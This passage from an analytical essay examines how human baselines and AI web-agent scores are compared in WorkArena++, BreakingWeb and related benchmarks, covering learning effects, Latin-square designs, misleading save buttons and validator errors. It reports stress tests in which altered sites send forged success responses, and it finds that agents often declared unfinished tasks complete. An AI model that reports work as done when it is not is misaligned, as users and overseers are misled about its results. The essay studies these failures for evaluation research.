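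The warm attempt therefore mostly measures the learning of one particular task. WorkArena++ almost ruled out that kind of learning by rarely giving anyone the same task twice, but its volunteers seem to have gained an advantage that carries over between different tasks. BreakingWeb's warm results don't estimate that advantage. They also don't put a firm upper limit on it, because a repeat attempt follows only one earlier exposure, while knowledge of a product can build up over a whole session.

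Such knowledge probably built up during BreakingWeb's cold attempts too. Each main annotator did 70 task versions, twice each, on at most seven sites, an average of at least ten versions per site. By their last cold attempt on a site, they already knew it well. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that cold attempts are "not literally cold", but the reason they give is that annotators may use the real counterparts of these websites in their own lives.

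To measure carry-over, researchers would have to vary the task order so that the same task comes early in some people's sessions and late in others', and then compare the results.

### Agents start afresh

The BreakingWeb agents could not learn in any of these ways. Each run began with a fresh copy of the site's data, a fresh browser and a fresh conversation with the model, and nothing carried over between tasks or between the two versions of a task. The WorkArena++ agents also kept nothing from one task to the next.

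When an agent's runs share no memory, researchers can do them in parallel and in any order, and others can repeat any one of them separately. But researchers can't reset a person's memory between tasks, so the equation for the measured gap has a learning term for people and none for agents. The mismatch is greatest when researchers compare people's warm attempts with an agent's only attempt, as Yin and colleagues do in one of their comparisons.

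A fair counterpart to a warm attempt would be to reset the site and let the agent try again with a record of what it did the first time. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) describes an agent, SCOPE, that does something similar by keeping useful routines and notes on its failures. In one WebArena shopping task, SCOPE learned on its first attempt how to reach the order page and noted that it had gone to the contact page by mistake. On the second and third attempts it went straight to the orders but got stuck paging through them. On the fourth it found a setting that shows more orders per page, but still failed. It succeeded on the fifth by combining the route with the setting. This is learning from experience, but it took four failures, and it is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration.

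### Two ways to remove the mismatch

One remedy is to count only each person's first task. Neither people nor agents then benefit from earlier tasks, and the agents need no changes. However, this discards much of the data. WorkArena++ would have kept 15 of its 98 attempts, and at a success rate near 94% the standard error would have grown from about 2.4 percentage points to about 6. People would also have to learn an unfamiliar console during the one task that counts, unless they could first practise with it on an unrelated website.

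First exposures also measure only how people perform when a task is new to them. Someone who processes tickets for a living does thousands of them in the same software, and the first is the least typical. A comparison of an agent with an employee over a month includes the employee's ability to learn.

The other remedy is to let agents learn as well. Usually a model writes a short note after each task, and the harness adds relevant notes to the prompt for later tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites early results in which reusing workflows raised success rates by a relative 24.6% on the Mind2Web benchmark and 51.1% on WebArena. The baseline agents were much weaker than current ones.

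With a stronger agent, most of the benefit disappears. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two methods using GPT-5-mini, which scored 54.8% on WebArena without notes. Agent Workflow Memory, which saves step-by-step routines from successful attempts, lowered the score by 0.7 points. ReasoningBank, which saves more general advice from both successes and failures, raised it by 1.5 points, a difference that chance could easily produce over three runs. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the score by 4.5 points.

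Agents can learn bad habits this way. When the map website was slow or failed to load, Ye and colleagues' agent sometimes estimated a travel distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. Occasionally the estimate matched the expected answer, so the agent saved the method as a lesson and used it increasingly often. It also saved notes that said to call the site's programming interface, which it had no way to do. The notes also made results less stable. On the 180 GitLab tasks, the difference between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

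Notes also cost money, because a model has to write and read them. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better if they spend that computation on more steps instead. They gave a plain agent 15 steps per task and gave agents using one of three note-keeping methods 10 steps. On four WebArena sites with the model Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent succeeded 44.8% of the time and the others between 39.3% and 41.0%. The plain agent also did better with the two other models they tried. On WorkArena's L1 tasks, it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%. These results suggest that, on a fixed budget, adding notes is a poor way to give an agent its best chance against people. They do not show that notes are useless when everything else is equal, because the agents with notes had fewer steps.

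The most encouraging results come mainly from outside the browser. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) stored each lesson in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. Much of that gain came from retrying after a known failure, since giving the unmodified agent three tries added 10.9 points. More relevant here, adapters trained on failures at easy questions raised success on harder, unseen ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, compared with 43% for an agent that got a second try and no lessons. If that held for web tasks, agents would have something like the volunteers' growing familiarity with ServiceNow.

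For now, counting first exposures is the better remedy when the question is who can do a given task. Letting agents keep notes would not reliably offset what people learn, because Bechard and colleagues' note-keeping agent gained only a few points on business software, and Ye and colleagues found changes in both directions. Subtracting a few points from the human score to allow for learning would be a guess, because no study here has measured how much people's success on one web task improves after they do other tasks.

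If the question is about sustained work, agents should be allowed to learn under conditions close to those people had. For WorkArena++, a matched test would give an agent one volunteer's tasks in the same order, tell it whether it solved each one, and clear its notes before the next volunteer's set. Most memory studies run an agent through a long stream of tasks, which gives it far more experience than any volunteer had. In matched sessions, if a person improved more than the agent between the first task and the seventh, that would be a real advantage, and there would be no reason to correct for it.

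## What random task order corrects and what it leaves

The two versions of the WorkArena++ paper deal with learning differently. In the first, Boisvert and colleagues wrote that volunteers did their tasks in random order, which "mitigates this issue". In the second, they dropped that sentence and argued instead that only three of the 15 volunteers saw the same task twice, and that each repeat was at the other level. They also present growing familiarity with the interface as a hypothesis, and no longer give the order of the tasks when they describe the human study.

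Random order keeps a task from looking easy merely because people tended to do it late. But neither reply removes from the human score the improvement that carries over from one task to a different one.

### A seven-task session

In a hypothetical study, everyone does the same seven equally hard tasks, and success depends only on how many tasks a person has already done.

| Position in the session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
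|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 86% | 89% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Gain over first exposure (points) | 0 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

If all participants do the tasks in the same order, they score 80% on the first task and 94% on the last. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first task is much harder.

Random order fixes this by making each task equally likely to fall in any position. All seven tasks then have the same expected position, 4, and the same expected score, as they should. That score is the average of the seven rates, 625/7 or 89.3%. The same goes for groups of tasks, so a study can compare L2 with L3, or planning with memorisation, without favouring whichever group came later.

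The overall average is also 89.3%, whatever the order. Every complete session contains one first task, one second task and so on, so shuffling only changes which tasks benefit from learning. The baseline is 9.3 points above people's 80% success rate on first exposure, so the learning term in the equation for the measured gap is 9.3 points with or without shuffling. Random order therefore doesn't correct the comparison between people and agents, and neither does giving each participant a randomised subset of tasks, as Hsu and colleagues did for WebDS.

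The size of the error depends on how long people work. If everyone in the example stopped after four tasks, the average would be 86.5%. Two studies with identical people and equally hard tasks could report baselines almost three points apart because one had longer sessions.

Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, reached a similar conclusion about psychology experiments. To measure how people perform without practice, researchers should give each person only one of the tasks. If they want to measure practised performance, they can let participants practise until they stop improving and then start scoring.

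Even with random order, the comparison between tasks depends on how much practice people have had, because practice helps more on some tasks than others. Suppose one task needs a field hidden in a tab, and people's success on it rises by 20 points once they know to open tabs, while another task has no hidden field. The average scores correctly compare the two tasks for people in the middle of a session, but understate how much harder the hidden field makes the first task for a newcomer.

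Moving a question later in an exam affects some questions much more than others. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* cites research on the Graduate Record Exam, a US graduate admissions test, in which moving a question from early to late changed the share of correct answers by between -17 and +3 percentage points. The falls are probably mostly due to fatigue, which could also affect people in a long web study.

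### Shuffling, Latin squares and Williams designs

The simplest method is to draw a fresh random order for each person. This balances task positions only on average. With four people and four tasks, there is a 32% chance that nobody does a given task first. In WorkArena++, each task instance had only about one attempt, so it had only one position in the order.

Chance differences in task position affect success rates much less than ordinary variation between passes and failures does. The reported scores imply that volunteers made eight attempts at L3 planning tasks. With the learning curve in the example, differences in position would give the average of eight attempts a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with about 11 from ordinary variation. More attempts would shrink both errors at the same rate. Balancing positions is more useful for completion times, which change much more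 with practice.

Counterbalancing assigns task orders so that each task appears equally often in each position. The usual tool is a Latin square, a grid in which every task occurs once in each row and once in each column. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed the design in 1925 for crop trials, where the rows and columns were strips of a field with different soil (Richardson, 2018, *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*). In a human study, each row is a person's session and each column is a position in that session.

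These two grids for four tasks, A to D, come from Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page of an online statistics course.

| Person | Plain Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B |
| 4 | D A B C | D C B A |

In both grids, every task appears once in each position. But the plain square rotates a single sequence, so three of the four people do B immediately after A. If people learn where the list filters are while doing A, and B requires a filter, B will look easier than it is.

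In the Williams design, each task comes immediately after every other task exactly once. Each task also comes somewhere before every other task in two of the four sessions, and somewhere after it in the other two. This second property matters for software because a person who discovers a menu on the first task will probably still know about it on the fourth. Penn State's course, however, mostly considers the effect of the treatment just before, on the grounds that older effects are usually negligible, which is reasonable for a drug that leaves the body between doses.

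*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) showed that balancing residual effects takes only as many orders as there are tasks if the number of tasks is even, but twice as many if it is odd. Seven tasks therefore need 14 orders. Fourteen people doing seven tasks each would make 98 attempts, the same number as the curriculum in WorkArena++. But they would cover only seven task instances instead of 98, which few benchmarks could accept.

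A compromise is to let each letter stand for a category, such as one of the five skills in WorkArena++, and draw a different task from that category for each person. Five skills need 10 orders. This balances position across skills but not across individual tasks.

Fisher wanted researchers to choose their Latin square at random from all the possible ones. Richardson notes that this conflicts with a Williams design, because shuffling the columns usually destroys the balance in which tasks follow which. For six tasks, only four of the 120 ways of rearranging the last five columns preserve it. But researchers can randomise which task each letter stands for and which person gets which row, as the SAS software manual *The PLAN Procedure* recommends. This keeps the balance and prevents anyone from choosing a convenient order.

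### When one task changes another

Counterbalancing works well if any earlier task helps with any later one by about the same amount, but often the amounts differ. Carry-over, the effect of a particular earlier task on a later one, can be much stronger from task A to task B than from B to A. In 1966, the psychologists E. C. Poulton and P. R. Freeman warned that this asymmetric transfer can distort even balanced experiments.

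In WorkArena++, how much people learn from one level for the other could depend on which they do first. Someone who does the explicit L2 version of a workflow first has already seen the steps that the L3 ticket leaves out. Doing the L3 version first helps less, because the L2 instructions list the steps anyway.

Suppose people succeed on 90% of explicit versions and 70% of ticket versions when they do that version first. Doing the explicit version first raises success on the ticket version to 85%, while doing the ticket version first raises success on the explicit version only to 92%. Half the participants follow each order.

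| Order | Explicit version | Ticket version | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit first | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Ticket first | 92% | 70% | 81% |
| Average for the version | 91% | 77.5% | |

Each version came first equally often, yet the measured difference between them is 13.5 points instead of 20. If both versions had gained the same amount from coming second, the difference would still have been 20.

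Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the very different presentation of the two levels further reduces the risk of learning from a repeat. This is plausible when the ticket version comes first. When it comes second, the difference in presentation makes the earlier task useful, and the steps stay the same even though the names and values are new. The researchers do not report which version the three volunteers with a repeat saw first. But each had only one repeat, so at most three of the 98 attempts could have benefited, and learning from repeats can't have raised the overall score by more than about three points.

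Transfer can also hurt performance. Poulton later suggested that people learn a strategy in one condition and keep using it where it no longer fits. In an easy WorkArena++ expense task, the explicit message is to delete duplicates, "keeping only one". A volunteer who learned from this that it doesn't matter which duplicate they keep might skip the article when given a harder ticket, where the rules determine which expense to keep.

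Random order may even encourage asymmetric transfer. According to *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* (2025), this transfer is greatest when conditions require different strategies, the strategies are unobtrusive, and the conditions are randomly mixed within a block. The researchers therefore gave each condition to a separate group. A session that shuffles explicit and ticket tasks together has at least two of these three features.

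One check is to compare people who worked in different orders, as MacKenzie recommends for studies of human-computer interaction in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*. In the example, the explicit-first group averages 6.5 points more than the ticket-first group, which equals the error in the measured difference between versions. In a real study, a difference between the groups could also arise because one group is more able. With seven or eight people per group, a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

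*The asymmetric list shift effect* (2026) shows how much order can matter. Three of its experiments used the colour-word Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Participants went through two changes in how often the word and colour matched, to test whether they adapted more to one change than to the other. The difference in adaptation came almost entirely from people who met one particular change first and was virtually absent in those who started with the other, so an average over both orders would have described neither group.

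The safest way to prevent this kind of transfer is to give the two versions of a task to different people, while giving everyone some tasks in each version, as Yin and colleagues did for BreakingWeb.

### Estimating the effect of position

Balanced orders are most useful when the analysis accounts for them. Richardson gives an invented example in which six people read three passages under three kinds of instruction. The effect of instruction is not significant (*p* = 0.26) when the analysis ignores which passage went with which instruction, but it is highly significant (*p* < 0.001) when the analysis includes that pairing. Of five sampled psychology papers from 2016 that used Latin squares to order their conditions, none appears to have included the design in its analysis.

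For a web study with pass-or-fail results, a suitable analysis is a logistic regression:

> log-odds of success = person's ability − task's difficulty + *b* × (position − 1)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 80% becomes ln(4), or 1.39, and 94% becomes 2.75. The coefficient *b* is the change in log-odds with each further task. It is positive if people mostly learn and negative if they mostly tire. The last term is zero for a person's first task, so ability minus difficulty describes performance on first exposure. Researchers can therefore estimate what people would have scored if every task had been their first.

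Borgonovi and Andrieu (2025) used a model of this form in *The Relationship Between Internet Use, Achievement, and Persistence in Digital Tasks* to study 153,603 students who took PISA, an international school assessment, on computers in 2018. They also let the effect of position vary between students and between schools. A web study would ideally do this too, since people learn at different rates.

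Learning may not follow a straight line in log-odds. In the seven-task example, most of the learning comes early, so a fitted line puts first-exposure success at about 82% instead of 80%. Using the logarithm of position would improve the fit. A separate term for each position would be even more flexible but would need more data.

To separate practice from ability and difficulty, different people have to do the same tasks at different points in their sessions. Suppose Ana does a task first and fails, and Ben does it seventh and succeeds. Ben may be better at it. But if Ben does another task first and fails, and Ana does that one seventh and succeeds, practice becomes the more likely explanation. A usable dataset has many such overlaps, a record of each task's position and enough failures to show a pattern.

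*Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Rose, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) used 48,986 answers from 1,598 vocational students to 339 questions in mathematics, science and reading. Each question had between 123 and 199 answers, but the mathematics and science questions averaged only about four answers in each of the 33 positions. The researchers found that the effect of position depended strongly on the order of the subjects, so a single coefficient would not have fully described it.

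WorkArena++ had about one attempt per task instance. A model with a separate difficulty for each instance would have to estimate 98 difficulties, 15 abilities and one position effect, *b*, from 98 results. Any value of *b* would fit equally well, because one could set each instance's difficulty to match its only result. If somebody solved an instance on their seventh task, the instance might have been easy, or the person might have been well practised by then.

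Rose and colleagues avoided estimating a separate difficulty for every question by treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. If the WorkArena++ tasks came in random order, the same method could in principle estimate *b*, but six failures are too few for a useful estimate. Even if all the volunteers were equally able and all the tasks equally hard, the standard error of *b* would be about 0.21. The fitted line in the seven-task example has a slope of 0.23, so learning that took people from 80% to 94% would be hard to distinguish from no learning. At the same success rate, reducing the standard error to a third of that slope would take about 750 attempts.

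## Misleading screens and the unsaved ticket

A person can complete every step of a web task correctly and still fail because the page looks finished before the server has stored anything. This happened to several volunteers in the WorkArena++ study, and the organisers responded with an announcement to everyone. The failures and the announcement therefore affect two terms in the equation for the measured gap: false failures and help given only to people.

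### The click after the last step

In an L3 task to order a standard laptop, the volunteer reads the ticket on the opening page, looks up the instructions, orders the laptop and returns to the ticket to close it. They change the "State" field from "Open" to "Closed - Complete", and the form immediately shows the new value. But the server's record doesn't change until they press "Update". If they stop before then, the ticket is still open on the server, and the validator, which checks for a closed ticket, marks the task incomplete.

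Boisvert and colleagues report that multiple participants had this problem and most had set the field correctly without saving it. They blamed a counterintuitive interface and announced that a ticket would not count as closed until the user saved the form with "Update", after which the error did not recur. They do not report how many attempts it affected or when in the session they made the announcement.

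According to the published scores, people failed only three of 49 attempts at L3, so unsaved tickets lowered the human score there by at most about six points, and possibly not at all. If "most participants" means at least eight of the 15, at least five of them must have saved the ticket before their attempt ended, unless the organisers let them start again. They had good reason to keep trying, because a console on their screen showed that the task was still incomplete.

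### Why people missed it

The design researcher Donald Norman uses "gulf of evaluation" for the difficulty of working out what state a system is in and whether an action has had the intended effect. The ticket form creates this difficulty because it displays the value the server will hold after the user saves, which is easy to mistake for the value the server holds now.

Usability researchers look for such problems with a cognitive walkthrough, in which someone works through a task and explains each step aloud. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) lists the method's standard questions, including whether users will see that an action has brought them closer to the goal. The ticket form gives users that impression one click too early.

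People also tend to forget steps that come after the main goal. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, call this a postcompletion error and give the example of leaving a bank card in the machine after withdrawing cash. They studied it with a computer game in which players followed a fixed procedure to destroy enemy ships. Players had to switch on a tracker before firing, and the error was forgetting to switch it off after destroying the ship.

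In one condition, players also had to recall letters while they played, which loaded their working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind at once. The researchers also divided players by working memory capacity. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reports that high-capacity players without the letter task made the error about 15% of the time, while low-capacity players with the task made it about 75% of the time. Byrne and Bovair proposed that people are more likely to forget the remaining step when they reach the main goal under a heavy memory load.

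L3 tasks have the same structure. Once the laptop is ordered, the job feels done, but the volunteer still has to close and save the ticket. L3 tasks also require people to remember details from several pages, although the volunteers could take notes.

However, people make postcompletion errors even when they know the forgotten step well. In *Post-completion errors in problem solving*, Li, Blandford and colleagues (2005) had students solve river-crossing puzzles in their heads. In some puzzles, the last step was to send the empty boat, or whatever had carried the passengers, back across the river. During training, all 36 students whose data they used recognised such a step as part of the solution, and 33 rated it very important. They still left it out on 44 of 96 occasions.

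Telling people not to forget does little. The 2005 paper cites earlier work in which neither reminders nor reprimands solved the problem. The 2008 paper describes a later experiment with the tracker game in which praise, reports of poor performance and retraining worked no better than practice alone. The error disappeared only when the researchers redesigned the task so that the final step came before the main goal.

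In WorkArena++, a single announcement was enough to solve the problem, which suggests that most volunteers had not known they needed to press "Update" and that the confusing form was a bigger cause than forgetfulness. The evidence is not conclusive, because volunteers had only three or four L3 tasks each and had done some of them before the announcement. The console may also have hidden later lapses, because anyone who forgot to save would see that the task was incomplete and, after the announcement, would know the likely reason.

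The console may also have made people look more reliable than they would be at work. In another experiment with the tracker game, a visual cue that appeared just before the final step eliminated the error, while a static cue earlier in the task had no reliable effect. An employee closing a real ticket has no console to flag an unsaved form, and may be interrupted just before saving it. In the 2008 study, 35 students ran a simulated doughnut machine that they had to clean at the end of each order, and were sometimes interrupted with 75 seconds of mental arithmetic. They forgot the cleaning significantly more often when the interruption came just before it than when it came earlier.

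### A real failure or a false one?

The unsaved ticket looks like an interface-induced failure, which is a false failure caused by a confusing screen, but one can reasonably object that the failure was real.

The ticket was still open, so in a real company a colleague might have picked it up and ordered a second laptop. Saving one's work is part of using office software, so a benchmark of routine office workflows should arguably require it. BreakingWeb, by Yin and colleagues, takes this view and counts a change that never reaches the server as a failure, even if the page displays "Saved".

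Boisvert and colleagues argue that some volunteers' experience with ServiceNow did not matter much, because the tasks "mostly evaluate planning and reasoning skills, beyond basic interaction with the product". By the same reasoning, a missing click on "Update" should not count against someone's planning. A volunteer who followed the ticket, found the rules, applied them correctly and chose the right final state had done all the planning the task required.

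The psychologist Chaz Firestone discussed this kind of problem in a 2020 paper on comparing people and machines. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they actually do under particular conditions. Someone can perform badly without lacking competence, and Firestone argued that a fair comparison must account for the different constraints on people and machines.

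Agents in WorkArena++ also made mistakes in carrying out correct decisions. BrowserGym gives each element on a page a numbered identifier, with a letter in front if the element is inside a frame (a page embedded in another page). In one case Boisvert and colleagues describe, the agent correctly decided to click the "Hardware" link, whose identifier was a252, but wrote 252 and got an error. Someone using a mouse can't make this mistake. Anyone who excuses the unsaved ticket because the planning was right should excuse this too, at least if the agent never recovers from it.

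The unsaved ticket is therefore a false failure if the score is meant to show whether people can plan and reason through the work, but a real one if it is meant to show whether they can finish the work in this software.

The answer also determines whether the announcement distorted the human score or corrected it. Suppose people get everything but the save right in 90 of 100 attempts and, without an announcement, leave the ticket unsaved in 20 of those 90. They then score 70% without the announcement and 90% with it. If unsaved tickets are false failures, people's ability is 90% and the announcement removed an error of 20 points. If they are real failures, ability is 70% and the announcement added 20 points of help. Either way, the same rule has to apply to the agent.

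### How pages mislead agents

Yin and colleagues deliberately built a similar problem into BreakingWeb. In one group of its altered tasks, the agent submits a change and gets a response that indicates success, but the server's data stays the same. The agent can discover this only by looking at the relevant record again. Six agents that read pages as text failed 70% of their 504 combined runs on these tasks, with failure rates ranging from 62% to 94% depending on the model.

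In one task, an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return, received a forged response and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal version of the site.

The volunteers left out the step that saves the record, whereas the agent took that step but didn't check the result. In both cases, the interface made unfinished work look complete.

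Agents often stopped too soon on the other altered sites as well. Yin and colleagues classified the text-based agents' failures and found that in 75% of them, the agent ended the run as finished even though a required change was missing. They call these "belief failures", but they classified runs by how they ended and what was missing, which doesn't establish what misled the agent. The classification also leaves out about 250 failed runs, all by the two Claude models. Runs of this kind mostly ended without the agent declaring it was done, and including the omitted runs lowers the share to about two thirds.

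An agent's own report of success was unreliable. On altered sites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that a text-based agent declared finished had failed.

People did better on tasks that mainly tested whether they checked the result of an action. They succeeded on 85% of these on altered sites, 10 points less than on normal sites. The text-based agents succeeded on 20% to 41%, a drop of 25 to 39 points. The agents had a larger set of tasks, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

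Agents that saw only screenshots tended to fail differently. For two of the three, most classified failures came from repeating the same action at least five times in a row.

Real websites cause similar problems without any tampering. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 privacy and security tasks, such as turning off marketing cookies, on 28 live websites. Of these tasks, 98 involved toggles (on-off switches). When agents had to find the right page themselves, toggles directly caused failures in 50% of those 98 tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, and in 65% for Gemma 3 27B.

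Gemini 3 Pro had 18 such failures and GPT-5 mini had nine, but GPT-5 mini often ran out of time or steps, and the count excludes those failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a zero for toggles and every other type of element, despite 25 failures that were not due to limits, so the attribution is probably missing.

A toggle is easy to get wrong because the right action depends on its current position. An agent that has to turn off a setting should do nothing if it is already off, but agents often clicked anyway. Ramesh and colleagues ran 62 tasks from both starting positions, and most involved turning something off. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 of them only when the settings started on, and another eight only when they started off. A person who can see the switch has less reason to make this mistake, though some websites make it hard for anyone to tell whether a switch is on.

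The study also describes a failure much like the unsaved ticket. Gemini 3 Pro had to turn off two communication settings on Steam, a games platform. It changed both correctly but didn't scroll down and click "Save Changes", so the site never stored them. This is a single example, but it shows that a strong model can make the same error as the volunteers.

Ramesh and colleagues also reviewed a sample of 288 failures by hand. In 135 of them (47%), the agent had mistaken what it had done for success. Only one person reviewed each failure, so there is no measure of how consistently the reviewers applied this label.

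### Different screens confuse people and models

People and models may have trouble at different points. Zhong and colleagues compared ten people with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in walkthroughs of two mobile apps, one for learning languages and one for booking trips. None of the ten had used the apps before. The researchers designed six tasks for each app around places where they expected users to have trouble.

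| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Potential failure points noted, average per person or run | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

When people were unsure, they often explored several options, while the models chose the most likely one. People also misremembered where they had seen things. One participant looked for the weekly goal setting under "learning plan", where she thought she had seen it during an earlier task, but it was in her profile. The models received a record of every screen and decision so far, and Zhong and colleagues did not see them make this kind of error.

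The models had some advantages in this study. The researchers had revised the prompts until the models navigated reliably, and the examples they give of earlier problems come from the same language app. When a model got stuck in a loop, it received a message that its action was not available and that it should try another. Both groups chose actions without operating the app directly. The models worked from stored screenshots, so there was no server on which a change could remain unsaved.

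The comparison is therefore weak evidence about who is better at using apps, and no evidence about who would save a ticket. It shows that a screen can confuse people without stopping a model. Models can sometimes recognise such screens. When Zhong and colleagues asked models to rate how confusing each screen was during a walkthrough, the odds that people had found a screen confusing were roughly two to seven times higher if the model had flagged it.

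### When the hint would matter

Boisvert and colleagues argue that their announcement can't explain the gap between people and agents, because the agents fail the first steps of L3 tasks and never get close to closing the ticket. They are right about the 2024 result. The L2 scores also support their conclusion, because the gap was almost as wide there and L2 tasks have no ticket to close. The hint may have helped with L2 tasks that change an existing record, such as removing a departing employee's name from a laptop, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 90 points.

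The description of the agents is not quite accurate, though. The ticket is on the opening page, so an agent can reach it without doing any of the work. In one example from the paper's error analysis, an L3 agent read the ticket as a record of work already done and set it to "Closed Complete". In another, an agent meant to order a laptop closed the ticket wrongly and reported that it had clicked "Update" to save the change, so it apparently handled the step where so many volunteers had failed. A hint about saving would not have helped either agent, because neither had done the rest of the task.

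This suggests a simple way to estimate how much the hint would be worth to an agent:

> gain from the hint = *r* × *m*

Here *r* is the share of attempts in which the agent does everything else correctly, and *m* is the share of those in which it would leave the ticket unsaved without the hint. For GPT-4o at L3, *r* was close to zero, so the gain was also close to zero, whatever the value of *m*. If an agent does everything else correctly in 80% of attempts and forgets to save in a quarter of those, the hint raises its success rate by 20 percentage points.

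The researchers' reply no longer holds once *r* is high enough that this gain matters relative to the gap being measured. Web agents from 2026 already complete most of the small ServiceNow tasks that Bechard and colleagues gave them, though L3 workflows are much longer. *m* is harder to guess. One WorkArena++ agent reported pressing "Update", while Gemini 3 Pro missed "Save Changes" on Steam. Researchers would need to run the same agent with and without the hint to measure *m*.

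The human score also mixes attempts made before the announcement with attempts made after it, and the paper doesn't separate them. If each of the 15 volunteers had lost one more L3 attempt to an unsaved ticket without the hint, the score would have been 31 out of 49, or 63%. This assumption is pessimistic, since several people might have found the button themselves, but it shows how much a one-sentence announcement could have raised the score.

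### Who knew that the task was unfinished

People also had help throughout the study from the console's "Validate" button and its constant automatic check. These didn't show what was wrong, but people could see when they shouldn't stop yet. That is quite useful feedback, although Boisvert and colleagues write that people received no feedback while working and "could only see if the task was currently incomplete or solved".

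The agents had no equivalent among the inputs the paper lists. The closest was the error message after a failed action, but an unsaved ticket doesn't trigger one, because choosing a new value from the menu works normally. An agent therefore had to judge for itself whether it had finished.

The agent that reported clicking "Update" had this problem. It planned to look for a confirmation message, then asked the user in chat to "verify if there are any further actions required". A volunteer in the same position could have pressed "Validate" and learned that the task was still incomplete.

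The check can raise the human score even if it doesn't explain errors. If people get 80% of tasks right at first and fix half of the others once they see that something is missing, they score 90%. When a wrong attempt does no lasting damage, they can also try one option, look at the status and try another. WorkArena++ has no results from people without the console, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

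The advantage could be large for agents, given how often they declare unfinished tasks complete in BreakingWeb. GPT-4o in 2024 would probably have gained less. Boisvert and colleagues found that agents often repeated an action that had no effect, and learning that the task was incomplete would not have told them what to do instead. The status would be most useful to an agent that has nearly finished and can work out what is left.

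### Fifty steps against no limit

Boisvert and colleagues gave people no action limit, to make the study simpler to run. They base their claim that 50 steps were enough for agents on the number of actions the oracle needs. But the oracle already has the solution, so it never opens the wrong menu or has to undo a mistake.

A limit can therefore look generous and still stop some agents. Ramesh and colleagues allowed 20 actions, not counting scrolling and waiting, and ten minutes per task. Their longest reference solution had 13 actions. When agents had to find the right page themselves, GPT-5 mini reached one of the limits in 81 of 200 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in four.

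Whether more steps would help an agent depends on why it fails. More steps would not help an agent that declares itself finished too early, which is why Yin and colleagues doubt that a longer budget would do much for their text-based agents. More steps also would not help the WorkArena++ agent that kept clicking on the search bar until its attempt ended. Boisvert and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-4o's attempts reached the limit.

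An agent that explores and corrects its mistakes has more to gain from a higher step limit. Zhong and colleagues' participants needed about 37% more steps than GPT-4, partly because they looked around when they were unsure. The WorkArena++ volunteers could also explore, and a limit based on the oracle's path might have stopped some of them before they found the "Update" button.

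## Correct work that the scoring program rejects

A validator false negative occurs when a validator rejects a task that the person or agent has completed. The WorkArena++ volunteers' unsaved tickets were correctly rejected, because they were still open on the server. False negatives can happen because a validator rarely checks the whole result. It compares a few pieces of evidence, such as a typed answer, a web address or a database field, with what the benchmark's builders expected.

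### What validators compare

WebArena uses most of the common scoring methods. If a task ends in a reply, the validator compares the reply with a stored reference answer. *Surfer 2* counts 45 tasks in which the text must match exactly and 176 in which it must include certain phrases. For some other replies, a language model judges whether the meaning is right. If a task ends on a particular page or with a change to the site, the validator checks the final URL or runs a short program that looks for the expected content.

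Exact matching rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form. If the reference is "21", "21 orders" fails. Checking for a required phrase allows extra words but not different wording, so "three and a half hours" fails if the phrase is "3.5 hours". This check can also accept wrong answers, since "121 orders" contains "21".

A model judge can accept a paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes and may score the same answer differently on a second run. *Surfer 2* puts the error rate of this kind of scoring at 5–10%. It replaces WebArena's text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Voting reduces random errors, but five copies of one model are likely to misjudge the same answers.

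Checks on stored data avoid problems of wording, but they can still reject correct work when someone reaches the goal by a route the builders did not foresee. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, includes a request to switch Chrome's interface to Korean. Human evaluators had labelled the task infeasible because Chrome showed no language selector. The Surfer 2 agent opened a terminal, changed the language with system commands and restarted the browser in Korean. Its developers left such runs out of their success rate, although a user who wanted Korean menus would presumably have been satisfied.

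Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. The Surfer 2 paper corrected the expected number of orders in one WebArena task from 24 to 21. Before that correction, anyone who counted properly would have failed the task.

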